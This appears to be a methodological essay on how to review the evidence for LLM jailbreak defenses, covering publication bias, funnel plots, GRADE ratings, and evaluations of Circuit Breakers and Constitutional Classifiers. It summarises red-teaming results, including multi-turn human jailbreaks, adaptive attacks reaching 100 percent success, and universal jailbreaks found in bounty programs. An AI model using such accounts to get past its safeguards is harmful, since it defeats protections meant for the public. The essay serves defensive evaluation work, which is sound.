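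The 18.65 percent is an average over individual responses. The share of requests for which at least one of the 11 attacks worked would be at least as high and probably much higher. Attacks based on role-play and templates, the most effective category, produced unsafe responses 35.7 percent of the time.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On responses that people had labeled, it missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At that false positive rate, even a perfectly safe system would have scored 37.9 percent on the benchmark, about twice the rate the team reported under attack. The judge's false positive rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark's own responses, so the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

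Readers also cannot treat successive versions of the benchmark as one series. The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in a later version, but Maple and colleagues caution against reading this drop as progress, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

### Differences between protocols

Using a common protocol removes differences between the tests of defenses within a study, but protocols can still differ greatly between studies. Three teams tested a self-reminder, an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests. Luo and Han found that it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 18 percent on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues found reductions of 31 percent on Mistral and 91 percent on Llama 3. Niloy and Rahaman found reductions of 80 percent on Mistral and 89 percent on Llama 3.1.

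The model clearly matters, but it can't explain why two teams got 31 and 80 percent on versions of Mistral. Niloy and Rahaman tested only 20 prompts from two types of attack and used the judge that miscounted refusals, so their figure deserves less trust. Xu and colleagues used 13 attacks, and the self-reminder's effect on Mistral ranged from nothing to 78 percent depending on the attack. A pooled figure for self-reminders would mostly reflect which attacks and models the three teams chose.

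## Checking for unpublished and selectively reported results

Reviewers can only combine the results they find. If researchers publish their good results and leave out the bad ones, any average, worst case or table will make a treatment look better than it is. Statisticians call this publication bias when whole studies are missing, and selective reporting when a published study omits some of its results. Medicine has statistical tests for missing studies, but they work badly on attack success rates (ASRs), so reviewers of jailbreak defenses need different checks.

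### Evidence from drug trials and animal experiments

Normally nobody knows which results are missing from the published literature. Antidepressants are an exception, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the US has to report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, to what journals had published.

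| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94 percent) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51 percent) as positive. The average benefit was 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the excess ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. Turner's team could not tell whether researchers and companies had withheld results or journals had rejected them.

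No regulator keeps such files on animal experiments, so Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, had to estimate what was missing. They pooled 1,359 experiments on 16 stroke treatments, with almost 20,000 animals. Only ten of more than 500 publications reported no significant effect on the amount of brain damage. In the published results, the treatments reduced the damage by an average of 31.3 percent. The team then used trim and fill, a method that estimates the number and results of missing studies from gaps in the pattern of known results. It added 214 experiments and lowered the average to 23.8 percent, so the published figure was almost a third too high.

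That is very close to the antidepressant figure, but the evidence is much weaker because Sena's team inferred the missing results, while Turner's team had them. Such inference can fail, as it did for the drug NXY-059. Trim and fill detected no missing experiments, but another review had found four unpublished ones, two of which showed no effect. Research on jailbreak defenses is more like the animal experiments than the drug trials, since no register lists what the teams have tried.

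### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot has a dot for each study, with the effect on the horizontal axis and the precision on the vertical axis. Precise studies gather near the true value at the top and imprecise ones scatter widely at the bottom, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, one of the bottom corners will be empty.

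Egger's test, from *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997), puts a number on the lopsidedness. Reviewers divide each study's effect by its standard error (SE), the typical size of its chance error. They then fit a straight line to these values against precision, which is 1 divided by the SE:

effect / SE = a + b × (1 / SE).

If the studies differ only by chance, the line passes close to the origin, so the intercept a is near zero and the slope b estimates the effect. An intercept far from zero means that imprecise studies report systematically different effects from precise ones. In the animal data, the intercept indicated larger effects in the imprecise studies for all 16 treatments.

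Funnel plots can fail to reveal missing trials. Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012), in *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, plotted the 51 antidepressant trials with published results and saw no sign of exaggerated benefits in small trials for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 trials were missing. With about four trials per drug, such a pattern would have been hard to see. They also tried a correction based on the relationship between effect size and standard error, but it overcorrected. For fluoxetine (Prozac), the standardized effect was 0.27 in the journals and 0.26 in the FDA's data, but the correction reduced it to 0.004.

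Funnel plots can also raise false alarms. Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998) replied to the paper that introduced the asymmetry test that the asymmetry it reported was probably due to true heterogeneity. *The case of the misleading funnel plot* points out that the test's inventors had themselves listed many innocent causes of asymmetry, and that many readers apparently read only the title of their paper. Cochrane's handbook also warns reviewers not to equate an asymmetrical plot with publication bias.

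A review of AI research shows how hard Egger's test can be to interpret. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. Egger's test found clear asymmetry when the review compared these combinations with people working alone (p = 0.002), but not when it compared them with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.44). The team suggests that researchers and journals care mostly about whether AI helps people, so only the first comparison affects what gets published. That is plausible, but heterogeneity accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in both comparisons, and it can produce asymmetry even when no studies are missing.

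### Why the test misleads on attack success rates

A funnel plot is most informative when studies differ greatly in size. Defense studies often use between 100 and 520 requests, because the benchmarks come in those sizes, and much of the variation in SE then comes from the ASR itself. For an ASR of p measured on n requests, the SE is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

| ASR | SE with 100 requests | SE with 520 requests |
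|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 5% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A test with 100 requests and an ASR of 5 percent has about the same SE as a test with 520 requests and an ASR of 50 percent. At an ASR of zero, the formula gives an SE of zero, and Egger's test fails because it divides by the SE. The formula therefore puts the lowest ASRs at the top of the plot, whether or not any studies are missing.

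If reviewers plot risk ratios instead, the best results appear at the bottom of the funnel plot because they rest on the fewest successful attacks. In the invented example with two static tests and one adaptive test, the SE of the log risk ratio was 0.44 for static test A and 0.05 for the adaptive test, although both used 100 requests per arm. Suppose five teams got the first result, five got the second, and all ten published. The plot would show large benefits among the imprecise studies and almost none among the precise ones, as it would if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Egger's intercept would be about −7, even though no studies are missing and the asymmetry comes entirely from the difference between the attackers.

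One fix is to use the number of requests in place of the SE. *The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism*, a meta-analysis of psychology experiments on social exclusion, did something similar because its effect sizes and SEs depended on each other. For defenses, this would avoid the arithmetic link between effect sizes and SEs, but if most studies used 100 or 200 requests, the points on the plot would have almost no vertical spread.

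Sample size is more informative in fields where it varies widely. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, examined papers that use machine learning to detect brain disorders and found that reported accuracy fell as samples grew. Accuracy should rise or stay level, because more data doesn't make a properly trained model worse. They attribute the fall to publication bias and overfitting (for example, from repeatedly tuning a model on the data used to test it), which both inflate accuracy more in small samples.

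They model the accuracy observed at each sample size as the true accuracy plus an overfitting bonus and chance error, both of which shrink as the square root of the sample size grows. They then assume that teams publish only results above some threshold, and work backward to the true accuracy. For detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, they estimated a limit of 88 percent (95 percent confidence interval 84 to 96), and a later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91 percent. Their schizophrenia estimate also fitted a later large study. For autism they estimated 87 percent (80 to 93), but a study with a sample of 1,026 reached only 75 percent, so even the corrected figure may have been too high.

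Similarly, a defense can look more effective than it is by chance, especially in a small study. Suppose a defense has a true ASR of 15 percent, and teams publish only results of 10 percent or lower. About one in ten tests with 100 requests would meet that threshold by chance, compared with fewer than one in a thousand tests with 520 requests.

### A grid of available and reported attacks

Reviewers can learn more by listing the results they expect and checking which are missing. *ROB-ME* (Risk Of Bias due to Missing Evidence), by Page, Sterne and colleagues, sets out a four-step tool for this. Reviewers choose which meta-analyses to check, record which eligible studies lack a result, consider whether whole studies may be missing, and answer eight questions about each meta-analysis. For the second step, they fill in a grid with a row for each study and a column for each meta-analysis, and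 ask why each absent result is missing. A missing result causes bias if the researchers left it out because it was disappointing, but not if they never measured it for an unrelated reason.

For jailbreak defenses, the columns can be attacks that were already public when a team posted its paper. The protocol should set the list of attacks and their dates in advance, so that reviewers don't pick attacks to make a particular defense look bad. The grid below is an invented example, and the percentages are attack success rates (ASRs) with the defense in place.

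| Paper and date | Attack A (January 2024) | Attack B (June 2024) | Attack C (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1, September 2024 | 4% | 9% | Not yet public |
| Paper 2, July 2025 | 3% | "Similar results", no figure | 6% |
| Paper 3, August 2025 | 2% | Absent | Absent |

Paper 1 reports results for every attack that was public at the time. Paper 2's team evidently has a result for attack B, and reviewers can ask for it. Paper 3 reports only the oldest attack, although the other two had been public for 14 months and five months. The team may have had a good reason, such as the cost of running an attack or a lack of the necessary access. Reviewers should be more suspicious if the team's code includes a script for attack B, or if an earlier version of the paper reported it.

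If a team never ran an attack, its evidence is narrower, which is mainly a problem of indirectness, but if it ran the attack and dropped the result, it has biased the record. Reviewers often can't tell which happened, but they can calculate how much the missing results could matter. Suppose a defense reduces the attack success rate by an average of 80 percent across four reported attacks, and two other attacks were available but have no reported results. If the defense did nothing against those two, the average reduction across all six would be 53 percent.

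*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, November 2026) makes a similar calculation in a review of 2,289 reports on AI systems that send each input to selected parts, models or agents. Among the reports on methods that blend several components, 47 percent didn't address computing cost. Of those that did, 43 percent claimed a saving, but the share falls to 22 percent if the reports that didn't address cost are counted as showing no saving.

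The grid should also have a column for false refusals, since researchers may prefer to leave out a method's drawbacks. In the same review, 21.8 percent of reports gave results for quality but not for computing requirements or delay, and only 1.8 percent did the reverse.

ROB-ME covers results that are missing from a meta-analysis. If a team ran five attacks and published only the lowest attack success rate, a result is available but the team selected it, and reviewers should account for that when they rate the study's own risk of bias. Page, Sterne and colleagues treat these as separate problems, so reviewers need to decide which assessment each unreported result belongs to and count it only once.

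### Inventors' results and outsiders' results

Reviewers can also compare the results a defense's developers reported with what other teams found later. Large gaps are easy to find. Nasr and colleagues, for example, found them when they retested 12 defenses. But they used stronger attacks than the developers had, so the gaps don't show that the developers hid any results.

To isolate selective reporting, reviewers need outsiders to repeat the original test with the same attack, model, requests and judge. In a hypothetical case, a defense's developers report an ASR of 4 percent, outsiders who repeat the test get 12 percent, and an adaptive attack then reaches 85 percent. Only the eight-point difference between the first two results could come from selective reporting, and chance or a faulty installation might also explain it. The other 73 points come from the change of attack. Later papers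 that rerun the defense as a baseline can provide the repeated test, provided that reviewers account for those authors' interest in the outcome.

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a similar gap for whole fields, defined as the share of findings that the literature presents as successes minus the share that hold up. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap for psychology at 56 percentage points (92 percent minus 36 percent). Calculating a comparable figure for jailbreak defenses would require retesting a random sample of them, rather than using the defenses that attackers found interesting enough to test.

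### Preprints and peer-reviewed papers

If referees and editors favor good results, peer-reviewed papers should report larger benefits than preprints. Mai and colleagues tested this in their review. They could not pool effect sizes or draw a funnel plot because the studies used different benchmarks and baselines. Instead, they counted the reports that claimed an improvement over their own baseline, separately for reports with a named journal or conference and for those that were only preprints, and compared the two groups.

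Of the reports with a named venue, 78.8 percent claimed better quality, compared with 73.5 percent of preprints. Adjusted for system type and year, the odds ratio was 1.33 (95 percent confidence interval 1.08 to 1.63). The odds ratios for claims of lower computing cost and shorter delay were 0.97 and 0.99, showing no sign of a difference. Mai and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with publication favoring gains in quality.

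The result has other possible explanations. Better methods may both produce larger gains and be accepted more often, and authors may improve a method while it is under review. A named venue is also only a proxy for peer review. Still, the comparison takes little work, and a reviewer of jailbreak defenses could repeat it within each class of attacker, using the reduction in ASR as the outcome.

A small difference between preprints and journal articles would not be very reassuring, because the comparison leaves out results that were never written up, and these may be most of the missing results. Chauhan cites a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Sena and colleagues cite research on conference abstracts in which investigators had never submitted manuscripts for 76 percent of the unpublished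 projects.

### The incentive to publish broken defenses

In drug and animal research, the main worry is that results showing no benefit will go unpublished. Security researchers also have an incentive to leave results that favor a defense unpublished, because breaking a well-known defense makes an interesting paper and conferences usually don't want failed attempts. We don't know how often this happens, because failed attacks leave so little trace.

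Suppose a filter's inventors report an ASR of 3 percent, and ten other teams then attack it with equal budgets. Two teams reach 90 percent and publish, while the other eight get about 10 percent and don't publish. The inventors' figure is biased downward and the published attack results are biased upward, but these biases don't cancel out. The three published figures average 61 percent, while the ten attacking teams averaged about 26 percent. A funnel plot wouldn't help, because the missing results fall between the low and high published figures.

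The eight unreported failures matter a great deal to someone who wants to know how much skill or luck an attacker needs. They hardly matter to a company that wants to know whether anyone can break the filter, and the company can check a published attack by running it again.

When failed attacks go unpublished, it is also hard to tell whether a defense with no published break is strong. In an invented example, 20 of 100 defenses would withstand a determined attacker with a given budget. Attackers make a serious attempt to break 30 of the 100, chosen at random, and succeed against the 24 weak ones. They publish those 24 breaks but not their six failures. Of the 76 defenses with no published break, 20 (26 percent) are strong, barely more than the original 20 percent. If the attackers had published their failures, readers could have identified six strong defenses. In practice, a failed attack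 would be weaker evidence that a defense is strong, because the next attacker might be more skilled.

### Registration and registered reports

Medicine's main remedy is to register each trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, after requirements to register trials and report their results had come into force. The share of negative trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's view rose from 11 to 47 percent, and the inflation of the standardized effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The typical newer trial was also three times as large, so the new rules may not account for all of the improvement.

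The update's list of trials gives a registry number for eight of the 15 negative trials. Journals reported six of those eight faithfully, compared with only one of the seven trials without a number. Five of those seven trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the difference may reflect that drug's history rather than an effect of registration.

Registration would probably achieve less for jailbreak defenses. Drug companies register trials because regulators and journals require it. Recruiting patients also takes months, whereas a jailbreak test can take an afternoon, so a team could run the test, look at the result and then register the plan. Sena and colleagues proposed using the existing system for regulating animal experiments as the basis for a register, but jailbreak research has no such system.

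Contests and shared benchmarks could partly address unpublished and selectively reported results. If the organizers announce the defenses, attacks and budgets in advance and publish every result, failed attacks appear alongside successful ones. Page, Sterne and colleagues are less worried about missing studies when reviewers include only studies identified before their results were known, and such a contest would meet that condition.

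In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. This addresses both incentives to withhold results, because researchers could publish a failed attack and inventors would gain nothing by hiding a bad result. Registered reports suit tests of finished defenses better than the development of new ones, because inventors keep changing a design as they learn what works.

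An adaptive attacker can't describe the whole attack in advance, but can commit to a level of access, a budget, a judge and a rule for stopping. The plan should also require the team to break a defense known to be weak, using the same method. Otherwise, a failure to break the defense being tested might only show that the attackers weren't very good. A company may replace the model or change the filter while the plan is under review, so registered reports are most practical for models and defenses that researchers can download and keep.

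For studies that are already finished, reviewers can write to the teams that developed or attacked each defense and ask which tests they ran but didn't report. The answers will be incomplete, partly because the teams with the most embarrassing results have the least reason to reply.

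## Rating the certainty of the evidence for two defenses

After checking for missing results, reviewers state how confident they are in the results they have. Most medical reviewers do this with GRADE, which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. Researchers have tested two jailbreak defenses, Circuit Breakers and Constitutional Classifiers, often enough to try GRADE on them. Circuit Breakers is a training method, and Constitutional Classifiers are filters that the AI company Anthropic built to block help with weapons.

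Each defense needs separate ratings for two kinds of attacker. A casual attacker copies public jailbreaks, knows nothing about the defense and gives up after a few attempts. A determined attacker knows how the defense works and can spend weeks adapting to it, but can only send messages and read replies.

### How GRADE works

GRADE has four levels of certainty, defined in *Navigation Support during Transitions in Care for Persons with Complex Care Needs*, a review of hospital discharge and similar moves. High certainty means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. At moderate certainty, the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. At low certainty, it may well be substantially different, and at very low certainty, it is probably substantially different.

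Randomized trials start at high certainty and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one, as in *High-flow nasal oxygenation during gastrointestinal endoscopy*. The five reasons to lower it are risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The reasons to raise it, listed in the *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, are a large effect, a dose-response gradient, and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

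A test of a jailbreak defense can reasonably start at high certainty if the researchers sent the same requests to the same model with and without the defense. The rating describes the evidence, so evidence that a defense clearly fails can be high-certainty. Reviewers match their wording to the level of certainty. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* uses "probably" for a treatment's effect on an outcome when the evidence is moderate-certainty and "may" when it is low-certainty.

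GRADE leaves a lot to judgment. *Effect of experimental and clinical pain on the spatial distribution*, a review of muscle activity, lowered a rating for inconsistency if I², the share of variation that chance doesn't explain, was at least 75 percent. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility* treated anything above 25 percent as a possible problem. An I² of 50 percent could therefore lower the rating by one level in the second review but not in the first.

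### Adapting the reasons to change a rating

Reviewers can use the answers from the adapted tool to rate risk of bias. If a defense's inventors ran every test, that alone seems enough to lower the rating by one level. An unfair comparison, or overlap between the attacks used for tuning and those used for testing, could justify lowering it by another.

Inconsistency means unexplained heterogeneity. If a defense stops copied attacks but fails against adaptive ones, the difference in attackers explains the difference in results, so reviewers should look for inconsistency only among tests with similar attackers. They can do this without a pooled average. *Shedding light on the non-operative treatment of the forgotten side*, a review on knee injuries, judged all five reasons for lowering certainty qualitatively because it did not include a meta-analysis.

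Indirectness covers mismatches in both the attacker and the model. A defense tested on a small model from 2024 may behave differently on a current one, and reviewers will seldom find a test on the exact version they care about. Reviewers can't rely on funnel plots to detect publication bias, so they have to ask whether anyone ran tests without publishing the results. Unpublished failed attacks justify lowering the rating only if the claim is about how hard a defense is to break.

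Reviewers need to take the most care when deciding whether to raise a rating. In medicine, a very large effect is a reason to raise it because bias alone is unlikely to produce one. In jailbreak research, a weak attack can produce one, so reviewers shouldn't raise a rating just because attack success fell from 90 percent to 2 percent. A dose-response gradient is more useful. If a team gives attackers steadily larger budgets and the defended model does better than the undefended one at every budget, a single lucky setting is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers could also raise a rating if the defense held up even when testers gave attackers help that real attackers wouldn't get.

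### What a clean result proves

Imprecision is hardest to judge when a test finds no successful attacks at all, because the result looks perfect. Kaur treats this as a question of what a clean result can rule out. If each request succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n.

The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to

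p = 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 requests, so if none of them succeeds, the true success rate is below about 0.57 percent, assuming the requests are independent.

That limit is useful, but a dangerous defense could still pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59 percent chance (0.999^520) of showing no failures in 520 requests. Bringing that chance below 5 percent would take about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

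Kaur doesn't conclude that benchmarks are worthless. A clean result on 520 requests is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent, because a system that fails that often would pass the test only 0.5 percent of the time. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent, so it should barely change a reviewer's view of which of those two rates is correct.

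These figures apply only to requests like those in the test. A defense that blocks every blunt request in a benchmark could still fail often on subtler ones. Near-duplicates in the benchmark weaken the result further.

An adaptive campaign counts as a single trial however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the last reply. Kaur would count a second trial only if someone started again from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. Ten failed campaigns would still be compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent per campaign. (With so few trials the exact formula is better than 3 / n.)

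One attack campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark requests. In Kaur's illustration, an attacker would break 90 percent of weak systems and 10 percent of strong ones, so a failed attack raises the odds that the system is strong ninefold. A benchmark would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to raise the odds as much when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.05 percent from one of 0.1 percent. But if the attacker would also break 85 percent of strong systems, a failed attack multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A team can measure how often it breaks weak systems by attacking a model it knows is breakable, but Kaur found that almost no laboratory reports having done so.

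For both defenses, a benchmark with no successful jailbreaks is adequate evidence about common failures. An adaptive test with none is adequate evidence only if it includes several separate campaigns by attackers who have shown they can break a defense.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues designed Circuit Breakers to interrupt a model as it begins to produce harmful text. They train the model on one set of harmful examples and another of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text internally. If r is the original model's representation of an example and r′ is the trained model's, the training tries to minimize

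max(0, cosine(r, r′)) for harmful examples, and
‖r − r′‖ for ordinary ones.

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the processing of harmful text away from its usual course, and the second keeps all other processing as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. The method is appealing because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, since every successful attack has to end in harmful text. It also adds no computation to each answer.

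In 2024, the team reported that circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by about 90 percent on a Llama 3 model and from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on a Mistral model. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1 percent. In a sample of real conversations, false refusals rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent on Llama 3 and from 2.0 to 3.4 percent on Mistral. Another model, Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with related methods, had an average ASR of 0.8 percent. The team limited its claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. Nine of the ten authors listed an affiliation with Gray Swan AI, the company that gave outsiders access to Cygnet.

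**Outside tests with fixed or white-box attacks.** Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) published the first challenge, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They improved one of the white-box attacks from the original evaluation and reached an ASR of 100 percent on both models, compared with the 9.6 percent on Llama 3 and 15.7 percent on Mistral that Zou and colleagues had reported. Part of the gap arises because the new test counted up to 20 responses per request. Without that change, the improved attack scored 51.7 and 57.2 percent. Schwinn and Geisler also point out that the attack requires access to the model's internals, so the result is relevant mainly to models that anyone can download. It has little bearing on the two kinds of attacker rated here.

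An automated attack developed for an undefended model did much worse. In *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), the attack had up to 200 attempts per request against a Llama 2 model with circuit breakers, and it succeeded on none of 100 requests. On AdvBench it succeeded on 10 of 520, or 1.9 percent. The two results are consistent because, by the rule of three, zero successes in 100 requests is compatible with any success rate up to about 3 percent.

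Circuit Breakers did much worse when attackers could send several messages in a conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attempted 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with up to three people trying each request for at most 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 51.7 percent of requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, while six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3 percent, according to figures repeated in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). Against Cygnet, people succeeded on 70.4 percent. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of zero for every attack on Cygnet except one white-box attack, which succeeded 7.9 percent of the time.

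Li and colleagues mostly work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing, so they had some interest in showing that people beat automated attacks. However, human reviewers and then a model checked each success to guard against false alarms. The more serious limitation is that they report no human attacks on undefended Llama 3. Circuit breakers prevented almost half of the successes if people would have succeeded on 95 percent of requests without them, but hardly any if that figure was 55 percent.

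In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran an automated multi-turn attack on Llama 3 with and without circuit breakers. A model judge scored 54.2 percent of the attempts against the defended version as successes, only slightly fewer than against the original. The team tried only ten harmful goals and found that the judge's scores didn't always match the team's definition of success. Its members work at Microsoft, and at least one helped invent the attack. Even so, this is the most useful multi-turn comparison because it includes the undefended model.

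Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack reached a 100 percent attack success rate against the defense on HarmBench. Under Kaur's rule, this result may count as a single trial, but it still shows that the defense can be broken.

For casual attackers, the best evidence is the common-protocol test by Xu and colleagues, who had no part in developing circuit breakers. The method did well on average but reduced the attack success rate by only about a quarter for some attacks. That variation among fairly similar attackers is a reason to lower the rating from high to moderate.

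We rate the claim that circuit breakers make little or no difference against determined attackers. Three independent teams found high attack success rates using quite different methods, and the only team that adapted its attack to the defense reached the maximum rate. We lower the rating one level for indirectness because that team had more computing power than most real attackers would.

| Outcome | Main evidence | Lowered for | Certainty | Conclusion |
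|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, casual attacker | Average reductions of 71% and 77% across 13 attacks | Inconsistency | Moderate | Probably reduces it |
| Attack success, determined attacker | 100% under adaptive attack | Indirectness | Moderate | Probably little or no difference |
| False refusals | Rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3, and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral | Risk of bias, indirectness | Low | May increase them |
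| Ordinary performance | Falls of less than 1% | Risk of bias | Moderate | Probably little difference |

The ratings for false refusals and ordinary performance are based on the inventors' own measurements. Indirectness is also a concern for false refusals, because the increase differed so much between two models that readers can't predict it for a third.

Another careful rater could rate the certainty differently for the casual attacker. Anyone can download software that automates multi-turn attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used such a program. If running it counts as casual misuse, the inconsistency is very serious and the certainty falls to low. The rater might also lower the rating because the tests used small models that are more than two years old.

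The rating for the determined attacker could reasonably go up instead. A company deciding whether to rely on circuit breakers alone for its most dangerous topics only needs to know whether anyone can get through. The budget is no reason to lower the rating for that narrower claim, and the certainty is high.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters around Anthropic's Claude models. One checks the user's message. The other scores the reply as the model writes it and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. The filters are named after the "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of harmless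 and harmful examples, and the team trains the filters on these examples, reworded and translated versions of them, and simulated attacks. The team can cover a new danger by editing the list and retraining the filters.

The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. If an attacker needed detailed answers at ten independent steps and had a 60 percent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6 percent. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker could fill some gaps from other sources, so this calculation supports using universal jailbreaks as the outcome but doesn't estimate risk.

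In its bounty program, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, working an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

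If each active participant counts as one independent trial, zero successes in 183 implies a success rate below about 1.6 percent for similar people making similar efforts. This is a respectable result, and most studies of defenses have no comparable one. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have used it.

The result also depends on requiring a universal jailbreak. In more than 30 reports, participants got an answer to the easiest question at the half-detail level. The usual measure counts an attacker as successful on a request after one harmful answer, and by that measure participants beat the prototype repeatedly. Comparing the absence of universal jailbreaks with the 100 percent for Circuit Breakers therefore doesn't show which defense is stronger.

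One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after a filter had flagged it, and did not count it against the filters. That is a fair way to judge the filters' design, but a rater judging the system as people used it could count the error as a failure.

The team then built cheaper, less restrictive filters against chemical weapons and ran automated tests on 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds it had kept out of training. The ASR fell from 86 percent with Claude's safety training alone to less than 5 percent with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters also added 23.7 percent to computing costs.

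The size of that test is misleading, because all 5,681 attempts pursued just ten questions. If attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the full set would carry about as much information as 190 independent attempts. The team also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its jailbreak dataset, which included these attempts. A reviewer using the adapted bias tool would therefore answer "probably no" to the question of whether the tuning and test data were separate.

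The bounty program's thousands of hours and the 0.38 points come from different systems, and at that stage no single system had proved both nearly unbreakable and nearly unnoticeable. The bounty hunters attacked the prototype, while the filters with the 0.38-point result faced only automated attacks.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a filtered model, with eight questions to get through. By Anthropic's account, four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, which showed that such a jailbreak could be found.

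*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports new bounty tests of four systems. The first uses filters of the 2025 type. The second judges each reply together with the message that prompted it. The third adds a first filter that takes little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In the fourth, which the team calls production-grade, the first filter reads the model's internal activity. The team counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as a universal jailbreak if it drew answers to all eight.

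| System | Attack messages | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks by bounty hunters | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Replies judged in context | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks against the previous generation took an average of 27 hours to find, as estimated by the people who found them. Bounty hunters spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade system and found no universal jailbreaks.

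Cunningham and colleagues rank the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand messages. The production-grade system has the lowest rate, about a quarter of the previous-generation system's, but the counts are too small to give the ranking much support. If those two systems were equally easy to break, a difference at least this favorable to the new one would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. Even that calculation treats every message as an independent trial, which Kaur's argument rules out. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the payments partway through.

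The zero for the two-stage system also needs a qualification. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This shows that a bounty program can miss jailbreaks that more capable attackers find. The result is credible because Anthropic had no incentive to publish it.

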